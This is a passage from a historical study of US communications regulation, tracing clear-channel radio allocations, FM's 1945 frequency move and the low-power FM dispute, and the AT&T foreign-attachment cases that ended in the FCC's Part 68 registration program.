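In July 1927 the commission had 698 stations to fit onto 90 channels, after setting aside another six for Canada. It had no legal division until June 1928, no engineering division until August, and a total staff of 57 that September (Federal Radio Commission, 1928). It relied on outside engineers, other agencies and the industry. Louis Caldwell, a lawyer who represented several stations at a hearing in April 1928, became the commission's general counsel two months later.

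Congress passed the Davis Amendment in March 1928 after southern and western members complained that the commission favored the East and Midwest. The amendment required the commission to divide licenses, frequencies, power and hours equally among the five zones. That June, stations in the northeastern zone had a combined power of about 228,000 watts, compared with 60,000 in the southern zone, which had slightly more people.

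There was a good engineering argument for giving some stations a channel to themselves. At night, the upper atmosphere reflects AM signals back to earth, which carries them hundreds of miles. A signal too weak to enjoy 700 miles away may still cause a steady whistle that spoils the reception of another station 1,000 miles away on the same frequency. A station alone on its channel at night could therefore reach farms far from any city. Engineers disagreed about whether the country needed 25 such channels or 50, but they agreed that nothing else would bring good programs to rural listeners.

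The commission issued General Order 40 on August 30, 1928, to take effect on November 11. It divided the band as follows.

| Channels | Who could use them |
|---|---|
| 40 | High-power stations, one per channel at night, eight channels per zone ("clear channels") |
| 35 | Regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, usually two or three per channel |
| 6 | Low-power local stations in all five zones |
| 5 | Stations of up to 1,000 watts in all five zones |
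| 4 | Stations of 5,000 watts in two or more zones |
| 6 | Canadian stations only |

Stations on the clear channels could use 25,000 watts, and up to 50,000 as an experiment. The equal division among zones served the West badly, because its zone received eight clear channels for 1.8 million square miles, while the Northeast received the same number for 129,000.

The order did not say which stations deserved the clear channels. In 1927 the commission had told its staff to judge stations by "power, priority, past conduct and program quality". It also wanted to disturb existing assignments as little as possible, as the broadcasters' and manufacturers' associations had asked. The criteria favored the stations that Hoover had placed in Class B, which had the power, equipment and long records because they had received the good frequencies first. The commission's secretary, Carl Butman, defended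 the approach by comparing the big stations to the trains of the largest railroads, which got the right of way and kept to their schedules. Its chairman, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan, partly because he thought some stations would get too much power. He had also complained that the commission relied on "big business minded" engineers.

When stations competed for the same assignment and offered equal service, the commission generally preferred the older one. A newer station could win if it was in a state or zone with too little service, or if its programs were clearly better (Federal Radio Commission, 1929). Good service meant regular hours, modern equipment and a mix of programs for the whole audience.

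Socolow (2007) reports in *A Wavelength for Every Network* that 38 of the 40 clear channels went to network affiliates. Some histories give the figure as 21 out of 24. That count probably describes an earlier stage, because the commission had cleared 25 channels in November 1927, and a newspaper headline in January 1928, seven months before General Order 40, reported that the chains had 21 out of 25. By either count, network affiliates held the great majority of the clear channels.

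The commission denied that it had favored the networks. It said that it had chosen stations on their merits, that most were independently owned, and that many had joined a network only after they received a good assignment. It cited WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, which joined a network after the commission raised its power from 250 to 1,000 watts so that President Coolidge could hear it clearly at his summer home. That is a reasonable defense against the charge of deliberate favoritism. But it also shows that a good license made a station more attractive to the networks, so the commission's choices helped them whether or not it intended to.

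### Educational and nonprofit stations

Colleges and other educational institutions ran about 12 percent of stations in the early 1920s. More than 200 educational stations went on the air before NBC started in 1926, and most faltered soon afterward. Some ran out of money. Hoover had also moved many educational stations to poor frequencies or made them share time.

In 1928 the commission ordered 164 stations to prove that they served the public interest. It let 81 continue without penalty, and 62 disappeared, including 32 that failed to defend themselves and 4 that surrendered their licenses. The rest had their power reduced, merged with other stations or continued on probation. These totals include both commercial and nonprofit stations. Another 47 stations gave up their licenses voluntarily between March 1927 and June 1928, and the commission ordered 13 portable stations to stop operating,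 which brings its own count to roughly 120. Hazlett says that about 200 stations, nearly a third of the total, soon left the air and that most of them were nonprofits. That figure presumably covers a longer period or more kinds of departure.

The commission's standards put even the surviving nonprofits at a disadvantage. It called stations that existed to spread a particular religious, political or social view "propaganda stations", though it said it did not mean this as an insult. It wrote, "There is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought". It preferred stations that offered something to everyone, and where it could, it gave the others part-time, daytime or otherwise inferior assignments. It conceded that advertising was also a private use of the airwaves, but made an exception because advertising paid for broadcasting. When the City of New York argued for its own station,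 the commission replied that public ownership gave the station no special claim.

Labor, religious and educational groups took their case to Congress in 1934, while it was writing the Communications Act. Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed an amendment reserving a quarter of all broadcasting facilities for nonprofit stations, which would have cut deeply into commercial assignments. Such a proposal, printed that spring in the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934), required that these facilities be as desirable as the commercial ones and good enough for the stations to support themselves. Commercial broadcasters fought the amendment, and the Senate rejected it by 42 votes to 23. Congress instead told the new FCC to study the idea. The FCC opened hearings that October and then recommended against reserving any channels.

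The historian Robert McChesney argues that this result owed little to public preference. In a passage that Foust quotes, he says that commercial broadcasters and their allies in Washington "continually postponed, eliminated, or defused any public examination" of the system. The broadcasters did lobby hard, and sending a decision to a commission suited them because it caused delay. But listeners' preferences mattered too. Socolow finds that Congress and the commission received many complaints about the networks in the late 1920s, but that these fell away in the early 1930s as audiences grew fond of network programs. According to museum.tv's *Communications Act of 1934*, the act caused little controversy at the time, which is consistent with either explanation.

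### One frequency for each network

The networks contributed to the shortage of channels by broadcasting the same program from many stations at once, each on its own frequency. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell estimated in 1927 that a single program sometimes occupied 20 to 40 channels. If a program on 30 channels had needed only two, 28 of the country's 90 channels would have been free for other programs at that hour.

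In a technique called synchronization, stations carrying the same program transmitted on the same frequency, matched so closely that their signals did not produce a whistle. Two Westinghouse stations in Massachusetts, about 100 miles apart and connected by a telephone circuit, started doing this in 1926 and reached more listeners without using more power. In 1929 a young Stanford engineer, Frederick Terman, suggested that the country could have 30 networks of about 100 stations each.

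In September 1928 the commission tried to push the networks in this direction. Under General Order 43, two clear-channel stations less than 300 miles apart could not carry the same program for more than an hour between 7 p.m. and midnight, unless they used the same frequency or had special permission. The commission reported strong protest from listeners, who would have lost network programs. Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) records five postponements, and the commission repealed the order in December 1929 without ever enforcing it.

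The networks opposed synchronization from the start. NBC's president, Merlin Aylesworth, told senators in February 1928 that it was possible but not practicable. When a senator asked whether his objection would be mainly a business one once stations could hold their frequency without a connecting wire, he answered, "Yes, sir." An affiliate earned money from both the network and local advertisers, and a station that had to stay on the network's frequency might have to choose between them. Synchronization would also have made room on the air for more competitors.

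After three nights of successful tests in 1930, Aylesworth accepted that the technical problem was solved, but he still argued that existing networks should not use synchronization. He also overstated the engineering success, because the signals of distant, powerful stations distorted each other in the areas between them, such as one near Wilmington, Delaware. Fixing this required extra transmitters, and an unnamed NBC source put the cost of a national system at up to $35 million. Synchronization might have suited regional networks sooner than national ones.

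Socolow thinks the networks defeated a workable alternative to protect their profits. His evidence shows what they wanted and why, but it is less clear that their resistance made the commission give up, because the listeners' protests and the remaining distortion were good reasons for delay. When Senator Robert La Follette asked in 1929 whether some influence was holding up the order, Senator Clarence Dill, the main author of the Radio Act, replied that he could not say. The commission depended on NBC, RCA and their affiliates for the tests that would decide the matter.

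### The network rules of 1941

A later attempt to limit the networks dealt with their contracts rather than their channels. NBC and CBS commonly forbade affiliates to carry any other network's programs. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, had exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to stations around the country. NBC and CBS enforced this rule, so people in towns served only by their affiliates could not hear the games.

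The FCC issued rules in May 1941. Because it licensed stations, not networks, it wrote them as conditions on station licenses. A station could not sign a contract that kept it from using other networks' programs or from rejecting programs it thought unsuitable. The rules shortened affiliation contracts, limited how much of a station's time a network could reserve, and restricted network ownership of stations. They also denied licenses to stations affiliated with a company that ran more than one network, which only NBC did. The rules applied to existing contracts after 90 days, and the FCC allowed extra time for networks that had to sell stations.

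The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) based the rules on the idea that Congress had left broadcasting to competition, unlike telephone service, whose rates were regulated. The FCC argued that the networks' contracts kept stations from serving the public as well as they could, but it did not claim that the networks had broken antitrust law. Dissenting commissioners thought the majority put too much faith in competition.

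NBC and CBS sued, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the rules in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had not limited the FCC to preventing interference, like a traffic officer. He gave the example of a town with room for only two stations, where one man could get both licenses and waste a frequency by broadcasting the same service on each. The Court also rejected the networks' free speech argument, holding that nobody has a constitutional right to a license. Coase later used Frankfurter's opinion as his main example of the mistaken belief that scarcity makes regulation necessary.

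NBC kept the stronger Red network and sold the Blue in 1943 to Edward Noble, a candy manufacturer. The Blue later became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). Robinson (1943), in *Radio Networks and the Federal Government*, already listed the Blue Network Company as one of four national networks, with NBC, CBS and Mutual. The rules added a competitor and gave affiliates more freedom over what they broadcast.

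They did little for anyone who lacked a license. The nonprofit stations did not get their frequencies back, and the powerful network affiliates kept the clear channels. Smaller commercial stations had been trying to open up those channels since the 1930s. The FCC started a general review of the channels in 1944 and did not settle it until 1963.

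## Claims about interference in FM radio, 1945 and 1998 to 2011

The stations that won the clear channels in 1928 broadcast in AM (amplitude modulation), which carries sound by varying the strength of a radio wave. Lightning and electrical machinery also produce radio waves of varying strength, which an AM receiver plays as static. In 1933 the inventor Edwin Armstrong patented a form of frequency modulation (FM), which carries sound by varying the wave's frequency. His version used a much wider channel, removed nearly all static and made it easier for stations to share a frequency. An unwanted signal spoiled AM reception if it was a twentieth as strong as the wanted one, but spoiled FM reception only if it was about half as strong.

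RCA supported Armstrong's work until 1935, when it asked him to remove his equipment from its station in the Empire State Building to make way for television experiments. Slotten (1996), in *Rainbow in the Sky*, reports that Armstrong accepted RCA's right to prefer television but objected to how the company dealt with regulators. In 1936 the FCC asked the industry how it should use the frequencies above 30 megahertz (MHz, or millions of cycles per second). RCA's witness, Charles Jolliffe, who had recently been the FCC's chief engineer, did not mention RCA's extensive FM tests. The FCC gave FM room for four channels and experimental television room for eight.

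Armstrong later obtained RCA's confidential reports on those tests and disclosed them. The reports helped persuade James Lawrence Fly, the FCC chairman behind the network rules of 1941, to allocate 40 channels between 42 and 50 MHz to FM. Commercial service began in January 1941. By the time the United States entered the war that December, the FCC had authorized 67 commercial FM stations, and the public owned about 500,000 receivers by the usual estimate.

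### The sunspot forecast

The war halted civilian radio manufacturing, and the FCC used the pause to reconsider its plan for the higher frequencies. At Fly's suggestion, the industry set up the Radio Technical Planning Board, whose panels of engineers recommended frequencies for each service.

The FM panel worried about interference from far away. Signals above about 40 MHz normally travel in straight lines and escape into space, so stations in distant cities can use the same frequency. But the upper atmosphere sometimes reflects these signals back to earth more than 1,000 miles away. The high F2 layer reflects higher frequencies than usual when sunspots peak, about every eleven years. Irregular patches called sporadic E, in a lower layer, reflect signals mainly in summer. Both effects become rarer as the frequency rises, and Armstrong himself had said in 1937 that there would be much less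 trouble at 100 MHz than at 40. Higher frequencies also had drawbacks, such as weaker reception behind hills and buildings.

Few stations had been on the air during the last sunspot peak, so nobody had good data. The panel consulted J. Howard Dellinger, the government's leading expert on how radio waves travel, who replied that the fear of long-distance interference "is not well founded". The panel then voted 17 to 3 to keep FM where it was.

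At the FCC's hearings in the fall of 1944, Kenneth Norton, an FCC engineer on loan to the War Department, presented charts based partly on classified military measurements and predicted serious interference at frequencies as high as 80 MHz. In January 1945 the FCC proposed moving FM to 84–102 MHz.

Armstrong found a mistake in Norton's reasoning. Measurements near Washington gave no sign that the atmosphere's F2 layer would reflect signals above 40 MHz. Norton had set them aside, arguing that South American signals would reach the United States by bouncing off the layer over the equator, where reflection is stronger. But a signal can travel at most 2,200 miles in one bounce, 1,100 on each side of the point of reflection, and the equator is about 3,000 miles from the big eastern cities. A South American signal would need at least two bounces, the last within about 1,000 miles of Washington,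 where the local measurements were a fair guide. Norton admitted the error but still predicted interference around 50 MHz at the next sunspot peak. Armstrong replied that Norton was forecasting a peak out of line with 200 years of records.

Part of the dispute was about receivers. The FCC's engineers assumed that a wanted signal had to be ten times as strong as an unwanted one, while Armstrong's system needed it to be only twice as strong. According to one observer at the time, manufacturers would not promise to build receivers that good, which made the FCC's pessimistic assumption easier to defend.

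At least two FCC commissioners wanted more evidence. In May 1945 the FCC announced new measurements to help it choose among three bands for FM: 50–68, 68–86 and 84–102 MHz. But in June the War Production Board said it would lift its freeze on civilian manufacturing as soon as Japan surrendered. The FM trade association also demanded an immediate decision, because it mistakenly expected to get 50–68 MHz. On June 27 the FCC chose 88–106 MHz without waiting for the measurements, and in August it extended the band to 108 MHz. According to a news report reprinted in *FM Broadcasting History*, the FCC rejected the advice of Armstrong, RCA, NBC and four of the planning board's panels, among others.

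The decision made every existing FM transmitter and receiver obsolete. The FCC pointed to converters that would let old sets receive the new band, and it let stations keep using the old band for a while. It also accepted testimony that factories could switch over in four months, although FM manufacturers had said it might take two years or more.

Nobody could prove that either band was better. The chairman of one planning board panel argued that the FCC should therefore consider cost, which favored the old band. The FCC instead left FM's supporters to disprove the forecast of interference, and it never said how much would be too much.

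### How the forecast fared

Sunspot activity peaked in 1947. That October, Norton wrote in *Sunspots and Very High Frequency Radio Transmission* (1947) that activity was at its highest since the discovery of radio. The strong peak weakened Armstrong's objection to the size that had been predicted. Sunspots remained hard to forecast, however. In 1955 Norton predicted that the next peak would be unusually low, but it was the highest on record, as he conceded in a new foreword to *Technical Considerations Leading to an Optimum Allocation of Radio Frequencies* (1959).

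It is harder to tell whether the peak would have ruined FM. Norton's 1955 report found that services between 25 and 60 MHz sometimes interfered severely with each other through both F2 and sporadic E reflections. But F2 interference is much less frequent near the top of that range than near the bottom, and the report dealt mainly with mobile radios and high-power links between fixed points.

Lawrence Lessing's biography of Armstrong, *Man of High Fidelity* (1956), says that none of the predicted interference materialized. In the summer of 1947 Armstrong had an assistant on Long Island measure signals from two New Jersey transmitters from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. for two months, and Lessing took the results as proof that FM worked in its old band. The results showed that a nearby station came in well, but they were much weaker evidence about interference between distant stations, because the FCC's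 decision had already moved most FM broadcasting out of that band, leaving too little there to test the forecast.

Lessing's stronger point is that the FCC gave most of the old band to television, which he describes as about 25 times more sensitive to interference than FM. The FCC called this assignment temporary, and by 1947 it was planning to give the band to fixed and mobile radio services instead, according to Television Digest. Still, if the FCC's main concern was interference, it had little reason to put television there at all.

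### RCA and the other networks

Lessing blames "the big radio interests" for the harm to FM. Erickson set out to prove in *Armstrong's Fight for FM Broadcasting* (1973) that the FCC deliberately protects the industry it regulates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026), Hazlett repeated a version of the story that year, calling the sunspot argument a "nonsense theory" that killed FM for 20 years.

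RCA opposed FM's move, although it is usually blamed for it. Even Lessing records RCA's opposition, and Harold Beverage, one of RCA's senior engineers, helped Armstrong's side dispute Norton's evidence. Armstrong's allies suspected that RCA's executives privately wanted FM to move, but Slotten found no evidence of this.

The push for the move came mostly from CBS and Cowles Broadcasting, and Slotten traces it to a fight over television. RCA had invested in television at around 100 MHz and below. CBS and Cowles were developing a color system that needed frequencies above 300 MHz, and moving FM into television's band would help dislodge RCA's system. Fly, FM's strongest supporter in government, also liked the idea because he thought it would give FM more room to grow. The planning board had asked for 75 FM channels, and the FCC provided at least 90.

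The move still helped RCA compete as an equal in FM equipment, because Armstrong's licensees, such as General Electric and Zenith, lost their head start. Because RCA had argued against the move, CBS comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, though CBS seems to have wanted to hurt a rival in television rather than to suppress FM.

The evidence that RCA acted against FM is better for the years before the war, when it withheld its test results. Even that period is more complicated than Lessing's account of it. In *Early FM Radio*, the historian Gary Frost found 83 American FM patents filed between 1920 and 1934, of which RCA held 44. According to Radio World's review, Frost shows that Armstrong learned a good deal from RCA's engineers while keeping his own work secret. Frost also concludes that Lessing's description of the first public demonstration in 1935, with its sounds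 of crumpling paper and pouring water, cannot be right, because Armstrong had not yet added the circuits that could reproduce them. But Frost's book ends at 1940, so it does not cover the 1945 decision, and RCA's relevant records apparently do not survive.

Other FCC decisions may have hurt FM as much as the move did. In 1945 the commission adopted a CBS plan that limited each FM station to a single city or market area. Lessing reports that this cut the power of Armstrong's station from 50 kilowatts to 1.2. The commission also stopped FM stations on high ground from relaying programs to each other through the air, so FM networks had to rent AT&T's lines. The big networks then put their AM programs on FM at no extra charge to advertisers, which left independent FM stations with little to sell. These measures directly benefited AM networks, and the case for them did not depend on sunspot forecasts.

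Armstrong thought the move had delayed FM by more than two years. In those years, Americans replaced the radios that had worn out during the war, mostly with AM sets. Armstrong killed himself in 1954, during a patent suit against RCA. FM's share of listeners did not pass AM's until after 1979, though the rise of television also held FM back.

### Low-power community stations

By the 1990s, FM stations were established firms with an interest in keeping new stations off a crowded band. In 1998 the FCC began taking comments on petitions for small community stations, and in January 2000 it created a low-power service for nonprofit groups. The new stations could use 10 to 100 watts and could not carry advertising. More than 3,000 organizations applied.

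The dispute was about stations close together on the dial. FM channels are 0.2 MHz apart, so the third channel up from 100.1 is 100.7. The FCC required a minimum distance between full-power stations that were three channels apart, but waived this rule for low-power stations. In a big city, almost every free channel is within three channels of an existing station.

The broadcasting industry submitted engineering studies it had commissioned, which predicted interference. A coalition of religious organizations hired Theodore Rappaport of Virginia Tech, who criticized those studies. According to MAP's *One Page Overview of Technical LPFM Issues Considered by FCC*, a summary by supporters of the new service, Rappaport agreed with the industry that proposed stations of 1,000 watts needed full protection, but concluded that stations of 100 watts or less would do no harm even two channels away. The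 FCC was more cautious, dropping the 1,000-watt stations and keeping the spacing rule for stations two channels apart.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's main lobby, took its case to Congress. National Public Radio (NPR), whose member stations also broadcast on FM, complained of interference too. In December 2000 Congress passed the Radio Broadcasting Preservation Act as part of a spending bill. The Act restored the distance rule for stations three channels apart and required the FCC to have an independent party test whether the rule was necessary. The FCC had been willing to license the stations on the existing evidence, but the applicants now had to wait for someone to show that their stations would do no harm.

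### The MITRE test

Independent testing can limit an incumbent's influence because the firms that would lose from an unwelcome result do not run the tests. According to DIYmedia's *Long-Overdue LPFM Interference Report Complete*, the study of interference from low-power FM stations was due on February 21, 2001, two months after the law requiring it. The FCC did not choose the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research company, to conduct the study until July 2001 (FCC, 2003). MITRE asked for bids on the fieldwork late that year and finished in March 2003. The FCC released the report that July, after a group of low-power supporters filed a freedom-of-information request for it.

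MITRE's contractors set up temporary low-power stations in seven communities and checked whether receivers tuned to full-power stations three channels away still worked. MITRE also ran laboratory tests. Car radios resisted interference best, followed by home receivers, clock radios and, last, portable sets. Radio World's *Uncommon knowledge* noted that even then, interference occurred only within about 50 feet of the low-power transmitter. According to the FCC's summary, MITRE concluded that the agency could reduce or eliminate the distance rule for stations three channels apart "without increasing the potential" for interference. It also recommended a stricter limit on stray signals from the new transmitters.

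The NAB replied that the report in fact showed harmful interference. According to Radio World's *Don't Ease Up on Interference*, the NAB also complained that MITRE had saved money by using a single listener to judge the sound, and had left out an economic analysis that Congress had required. The complaint about the single listener has some merit, since one trained technician may not hear what ordinary listeners hear. The missing economic analysis had no bearing on whether the stations would interfere. NPR's criticism was milder, and it generally supported adding more low-power stations to the band.

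### From the test to the law

The FCC could not change the rule without Congress. In February 2004 it recommended lifting the restriction, and the NAB called the study "deeply flawed". Senator John McCain introduced a bill that year, others followed, and the House passed one in 2009. President Barack Obama signed the Local Community Radio Act in January 2011, which removed the distance rule for stations three channels apart.

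The restriction lasted about ten years. MITRE's work took up roughly two and a half of them, and its report finding the rule unnecessary was public for the other seven and a half. The incumbents did not have to refute the report or win another vote, because the restriction stayed in force until Congress acted.

We can only estimate how many stations the restriction kept off the air. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites the FCC as saying that it eliminated close to 80 percent of applicants, and adds that it closed nearly every major market. Eighty percent of 3,000 applicants would be about 2,400. The number of lost stations must be smaller, because some applicants wanted the same frequency and others would have failed or given up anyway. DIYmedia estimated that the number of potential stations fell from thousands to a few hundred at best, mostly in rural and suburban areas.

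## Connecting other companies' equipment to the telephone network, 1948 to 1980

Applicants for low-power FM stations waited a decade for permission that the engineering evidence already supported. Makers of telephone equipment had faced a similar wait half a century earlier, and AT&T could impose it without help from Congress.

For most of the twentieth century, few Americans owned their telephones. The telephone company supplied them as part of the service, and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, made nearly all of them. AT&T kept other makers out through its tariff, the list of prices and conditions that a telephone company files with the regulator. From 1911 the tariff barred customers from attaching anything the company had not supplied or specifically authorized. History of Computer Communications reports that the Bell companies thought this ban on "foreign attachments"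 covered even a plastic cover on the directory in a public telephone booth. A customer who broke the rule could lose telephone service.

AT&T defended the rule as protection for the network and the people who worked on it. Telephone lines share cables, amplifiers and exchanges, so a faulty device in one house can disturb other people's calls or electrify a wire that someone is repairing. AT&T also argued that it could not take responsibility for a system it only partly controlled. The rule had a commercial benefit too, since it reserved almost the whole equipment market for Western Electric.

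### A cup on the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. When the telephone companies told dealers and users that the tariff forbade the device, some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948, the Hush-A-Phone company filed a complaint against AT&T with the FCC. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) corrects the common misunderstanding that AT&T sued the company.

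The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and heard final arguments in November 1951, then took more than four years to dismiss the complaint. It found that the cup did no physical damage to the telephone system. AT&T had argued that the clumsy attachment would lead people to leave the telephone off the hook more often, but the FCC considered this "largely conjectural". However, a caller who pressed the cup against the face for privacy sounded quieter and slightly distorted to the person at the other end. The FCC called this a public detriment and decided that it outweighed the caller's privacy.

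In November 1956 the federal appeals court in Washington set the decision aside in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States*. The court noted that AT&T did not object to callers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which could distort the voice more than the cup did. Either way, the muffled sound affected only the two people on the call. The court held that the ban interfered with a subscriber's right to use a telephone "in ways which are privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under this test, AT&T had to show that a device harmed the system or other people, not just that AT&T disliked it or that it made calls sound worse to the person who had chosen to use it.

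In a footnote, the court pointed out that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while Hush-A-Phone could not sell a competing product until the FCC gave permission. The court wrote that this "seems inherently unfair", especially when the FCC took years to decide, but it did not rule on the question.

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to withdraw any rule against devices that did no harm. The new tariff AT&T filed that April still barred devices that connected the telephone network to another communications system, even if they were harmless. The FCC let the tariff take effect, and for the next decade its staff cited the ban when people asked about such devices.

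### The Carterfone

Thomas Carter of Dallas started selling one of these devices in 1959. The Carterfone connected a telephone call to a two-way radio, so that someone in a truck or at a remote site could talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator at the radio's base station placed the telephone handset in a cradle. The device switched the radio to transmit when the telephone caller spoke and back to receive when the caller stopped. No wire ran between the Carterfone and the telephone line.

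Carter had sold 3,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966, although the telephone companies warned customers that they could lose their service. He brought an antitrust suit, and the courts sent the tariff question to the FCC. Bernard Strassburg, who headed the FCC bureau that oversaw telephone companies, was then studying how computers would use the network. In *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, the economic historian Temin reports that AT&T argued the Carterfone came from an unstable company, was not useful and might not work properly, in which case customers would blame Bell. The FCC had eagerly accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s, but Strassburg required AT&T to explain exactly how the device would damage the network.

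The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban in AT&T's tariff because other devices might cause harm. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the commissioners struck down the tariff for all interconnecting devices and held that it had been unlawful from the start, because it banned "harmless as well as harmful devices". They also rejected AT&T's claim that it needed to supply everything attached to the network, comparing the telephone system to a space probe, whose parts come from many companies. AT&T could still block devices that caused actual harm and propose reasonable technical standards.

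### The protective device

AT&T's new chairman, H. I. Romnes, was an engineer who expected computers to bring the company a lot of business. He welcomed competition, saying "The more the merrier". In September 1968 he showed executives a small box that would sit between a customer's equipment and the telephone line and screen out harmful signals. AT&T would supply, install and maintain the box.

Under the tariffs that took effect on January 1, 1969, customers could connect their own answering machines, modems and private communications systems electrically only through a device that AT&T provided, and the equipment's signals had to meet published limits. Equipment that passed sound through the air to an ordinary handset, as the Carterfone did, needed no such device. Customers still could not connect their own telephones, because AT&T insisted on supplying the equipment that sent dialing and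 other control signals.

AT&T charged the owners of competing equipment for the protective device, which could cancel a competitor's price advantage. AT&T's own modem already handled the control signals and needed no separate device. Suppose AT&T rented out a modem for $10 a month and a competitor could profitably offer an equally good one for $8. A $3 monthly charge for the device would raise the cost of using the competitor's modem to $11. Whatever AT&T intended, this fits the strategy of raising rivals' costs that Salop and Scheffman described.

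Competitors also had to wait for AT&T to finish the equipment that would let their data machines place and answer calls unattended. It was not ready when the tariffs took effect, and AT&T promised it for the middle of 1969. Until then, a competitor with a finished machine of this kind could not sell it for direct connection.

AT&T's internal committee reasoned that if the device were free, ordinary telephone customers would be paying for experiments by computer users. That is a fair concern, but Temin replies that ordinary customers could reasonably pay for the device if it protected their network, and that AT&T should have paid if it only calmed the company's own fears. He considers the charge more a mistake than a plot, noting that the committee seems never to have discussed its antitrust implications. He also sees advantages in the device, which spared AT&T from inspecting its competitors'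 designs. But AT&T had long connected equipment belonging to the military, the television networks and small independent telephone companies, apparently without trouble.

Many companies and agencies objected to the tariffs. The Justice Department wanted an investigation of the rule on control signals, and so did International Telephone & Telegraph, which could not sell telephones to Bell's customers. The FCC replied in *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) that the Carterfone decision let customers add to the telephone system but not replace parts of it. The commission allowed the tariffs to take effect without approving them and started informal technical talks.

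Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electric company demanding a monopoly on toasters, and feared that AT&T would win back in closed meetings what it had lost in a public hearing. He wrote that nearly every party except the telephone company and the FCC's own staff opposed some part of the tariffs. This was a slight exaggeration, since the oil industry's and retailers' associations, which had supported Carter, both asked the FCC to accept the tariffs.

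### The panel on electrical hazards

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the technical claims. The academy's panel of 15 included one member each from AT&T and Bell Laboratories, alongside engineers from Xerox, the computer maker Univac, a railroad and several research institutes. Its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (June 1970), found that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. The report's section *Transmission and Protection Considerations* covers the main hazards.

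| Hazard | How a customer's device could cause it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | A fault puts 110-volt household current on the telephone line | Injury or death of a telephone worker |
| Overload | The device sends too strong a signal | Noise, errors or lost service for other users |
| Crosstalk | The device connects one of the line's two wires to the ground | Other people's conversations leak into nearby lines |
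| False control signals | The device sends a tone near 2,600 cycles per second | Wrong bills, interruptions or disconnected calls |

Shock was the most serious danger. Telephone workers handled the thin wires without gloves, in cables of up to 2,700 pairs, while the other lines stayed in service. The protective equipment on telephone lines usually would not respond to 110 volts.

Overload came from a conflict of interest between users. Someone sending computer data could reduce their own errors by using a stronger signal, but this made service worse for other users. People speaking on the telephone had no such incentive, since they gained nothing by exceeding the normal volume.

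The panel checked AT&T's limit on signal strength by tracing how engineers had derived it. Long-distance systems sent many calls through the same amplifiers and worked best when the signal on each channel averaged 0.025 milliwatts. Random noise obscured more of a weaker signal, while raising the signal above that level made interference between calls grow faster than the signal itself. Because people on a call take turns speaking and some channels are idle at any moment, each user could safely send about twice that average, or 0.05 milliwatts. Some power was lost between the local exchange and the long-distance system, so the signal could be slightly stronger at the exchange, about 0.063 milliwatts. AT&T's tariff expressed this limit as 12 decibels below one milliwatt.

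So AT&T had not invented the hazards, and the panel found its limits reasonable. Some of the limits also served AT&T's plans. Those on the highest frequencies partly protected its Picturephone video service, and those on another band protected a new system for local lines that few places used yet.

The panel's finding that mattered most for competition was that engineers could specify the hazards clearly enough for "people with normal technical competencies" to understand and act on them. Protecting the network therefore did not depend on knowledge that only AT&T had. The panel judged that two remedies would work, separately or together:

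- the protective devices that AT&T's tariffs already required;
- a program of technical standards, with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance.

It saw no technical reason why either would significantly restrict innovation, and thought certification would give users more opportunities to innovate. It left the choice to the FCC because the choice depended on economics and on how the government wanted to organize the industry.

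### Registration under Part 68

In 1972 the FCC formed a joint board with the state regulators, who oversaw local telephone service. In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program, known as Part 68 after its place in the agency's rules. The program worked in five steps.

1. The FCC published technical limits that protected against four harms: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to telephone company equipment, malfunctions in billing equipment, and worse service for people other than those on the call. It took most of the limits from the telephone companies' own internal standards.
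2. The manufacturer had its equipment tested against the limits. Any qualified laboratory could do this, so the manufacturer did not need AT&T's cooperation.
3. The manufacturer applied to the FCC. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) lists the stages that followed: public notice, comments and replies, and then a decision. AT&T could object to an application, but the FCC decided.
4. The FCC gave approved equipment a registration number, which it could later revoke.
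5. The customer plugged the equipment into a standard jack, and the telephone company had to allow it. An owner's manual from Atari shows what this meant at home. Buyers of its modem had to call the telephone company, give the registration number and use the standard jack, and could not connect the modem to a party line or a pay phone.

The FCC's *Application for equipment registration* allowed a shorter form for types of equipment already directly connected on May 1, 1976. Companies could also register protective circuits they had designed themselves, so AT&T no longer controlled the supply of those either.

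According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000), the agency checked compliance itself because it found no private laboratories or standards bodies with the necessary expertise when the registration program began. It regulated only whether equipment harmed the network, not whether it worked well. A manufacturer could lawfully make an unregistered telephone, but telephone companies did not have to let customers plug it in, so few people would buy it.

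### The challenge in court

Some state regulators wanted to keep their own restrictions on customers' equipment. Because the same telephone handles local and long-distance calls, a state ban on connecting equipment for local calls could defeat the federal program. Several equipment manufacturers and distributors asked the FCC to rule that states could not restrict connection in ways that conflicted with its rules. The FCC agreed, and North Carolina's utilities commission and others appealed. In 1976 the Fourth Circuit upheld the FCC in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission*.

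State regulators, the Bell companies and the independent telephone companies then challenged the registration program itself. They lost in the Fourth Circuit in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Here preemption opened a market, whereas the federal banking agencies in Carpenter and Moss's example had used it to shield banks from state law.

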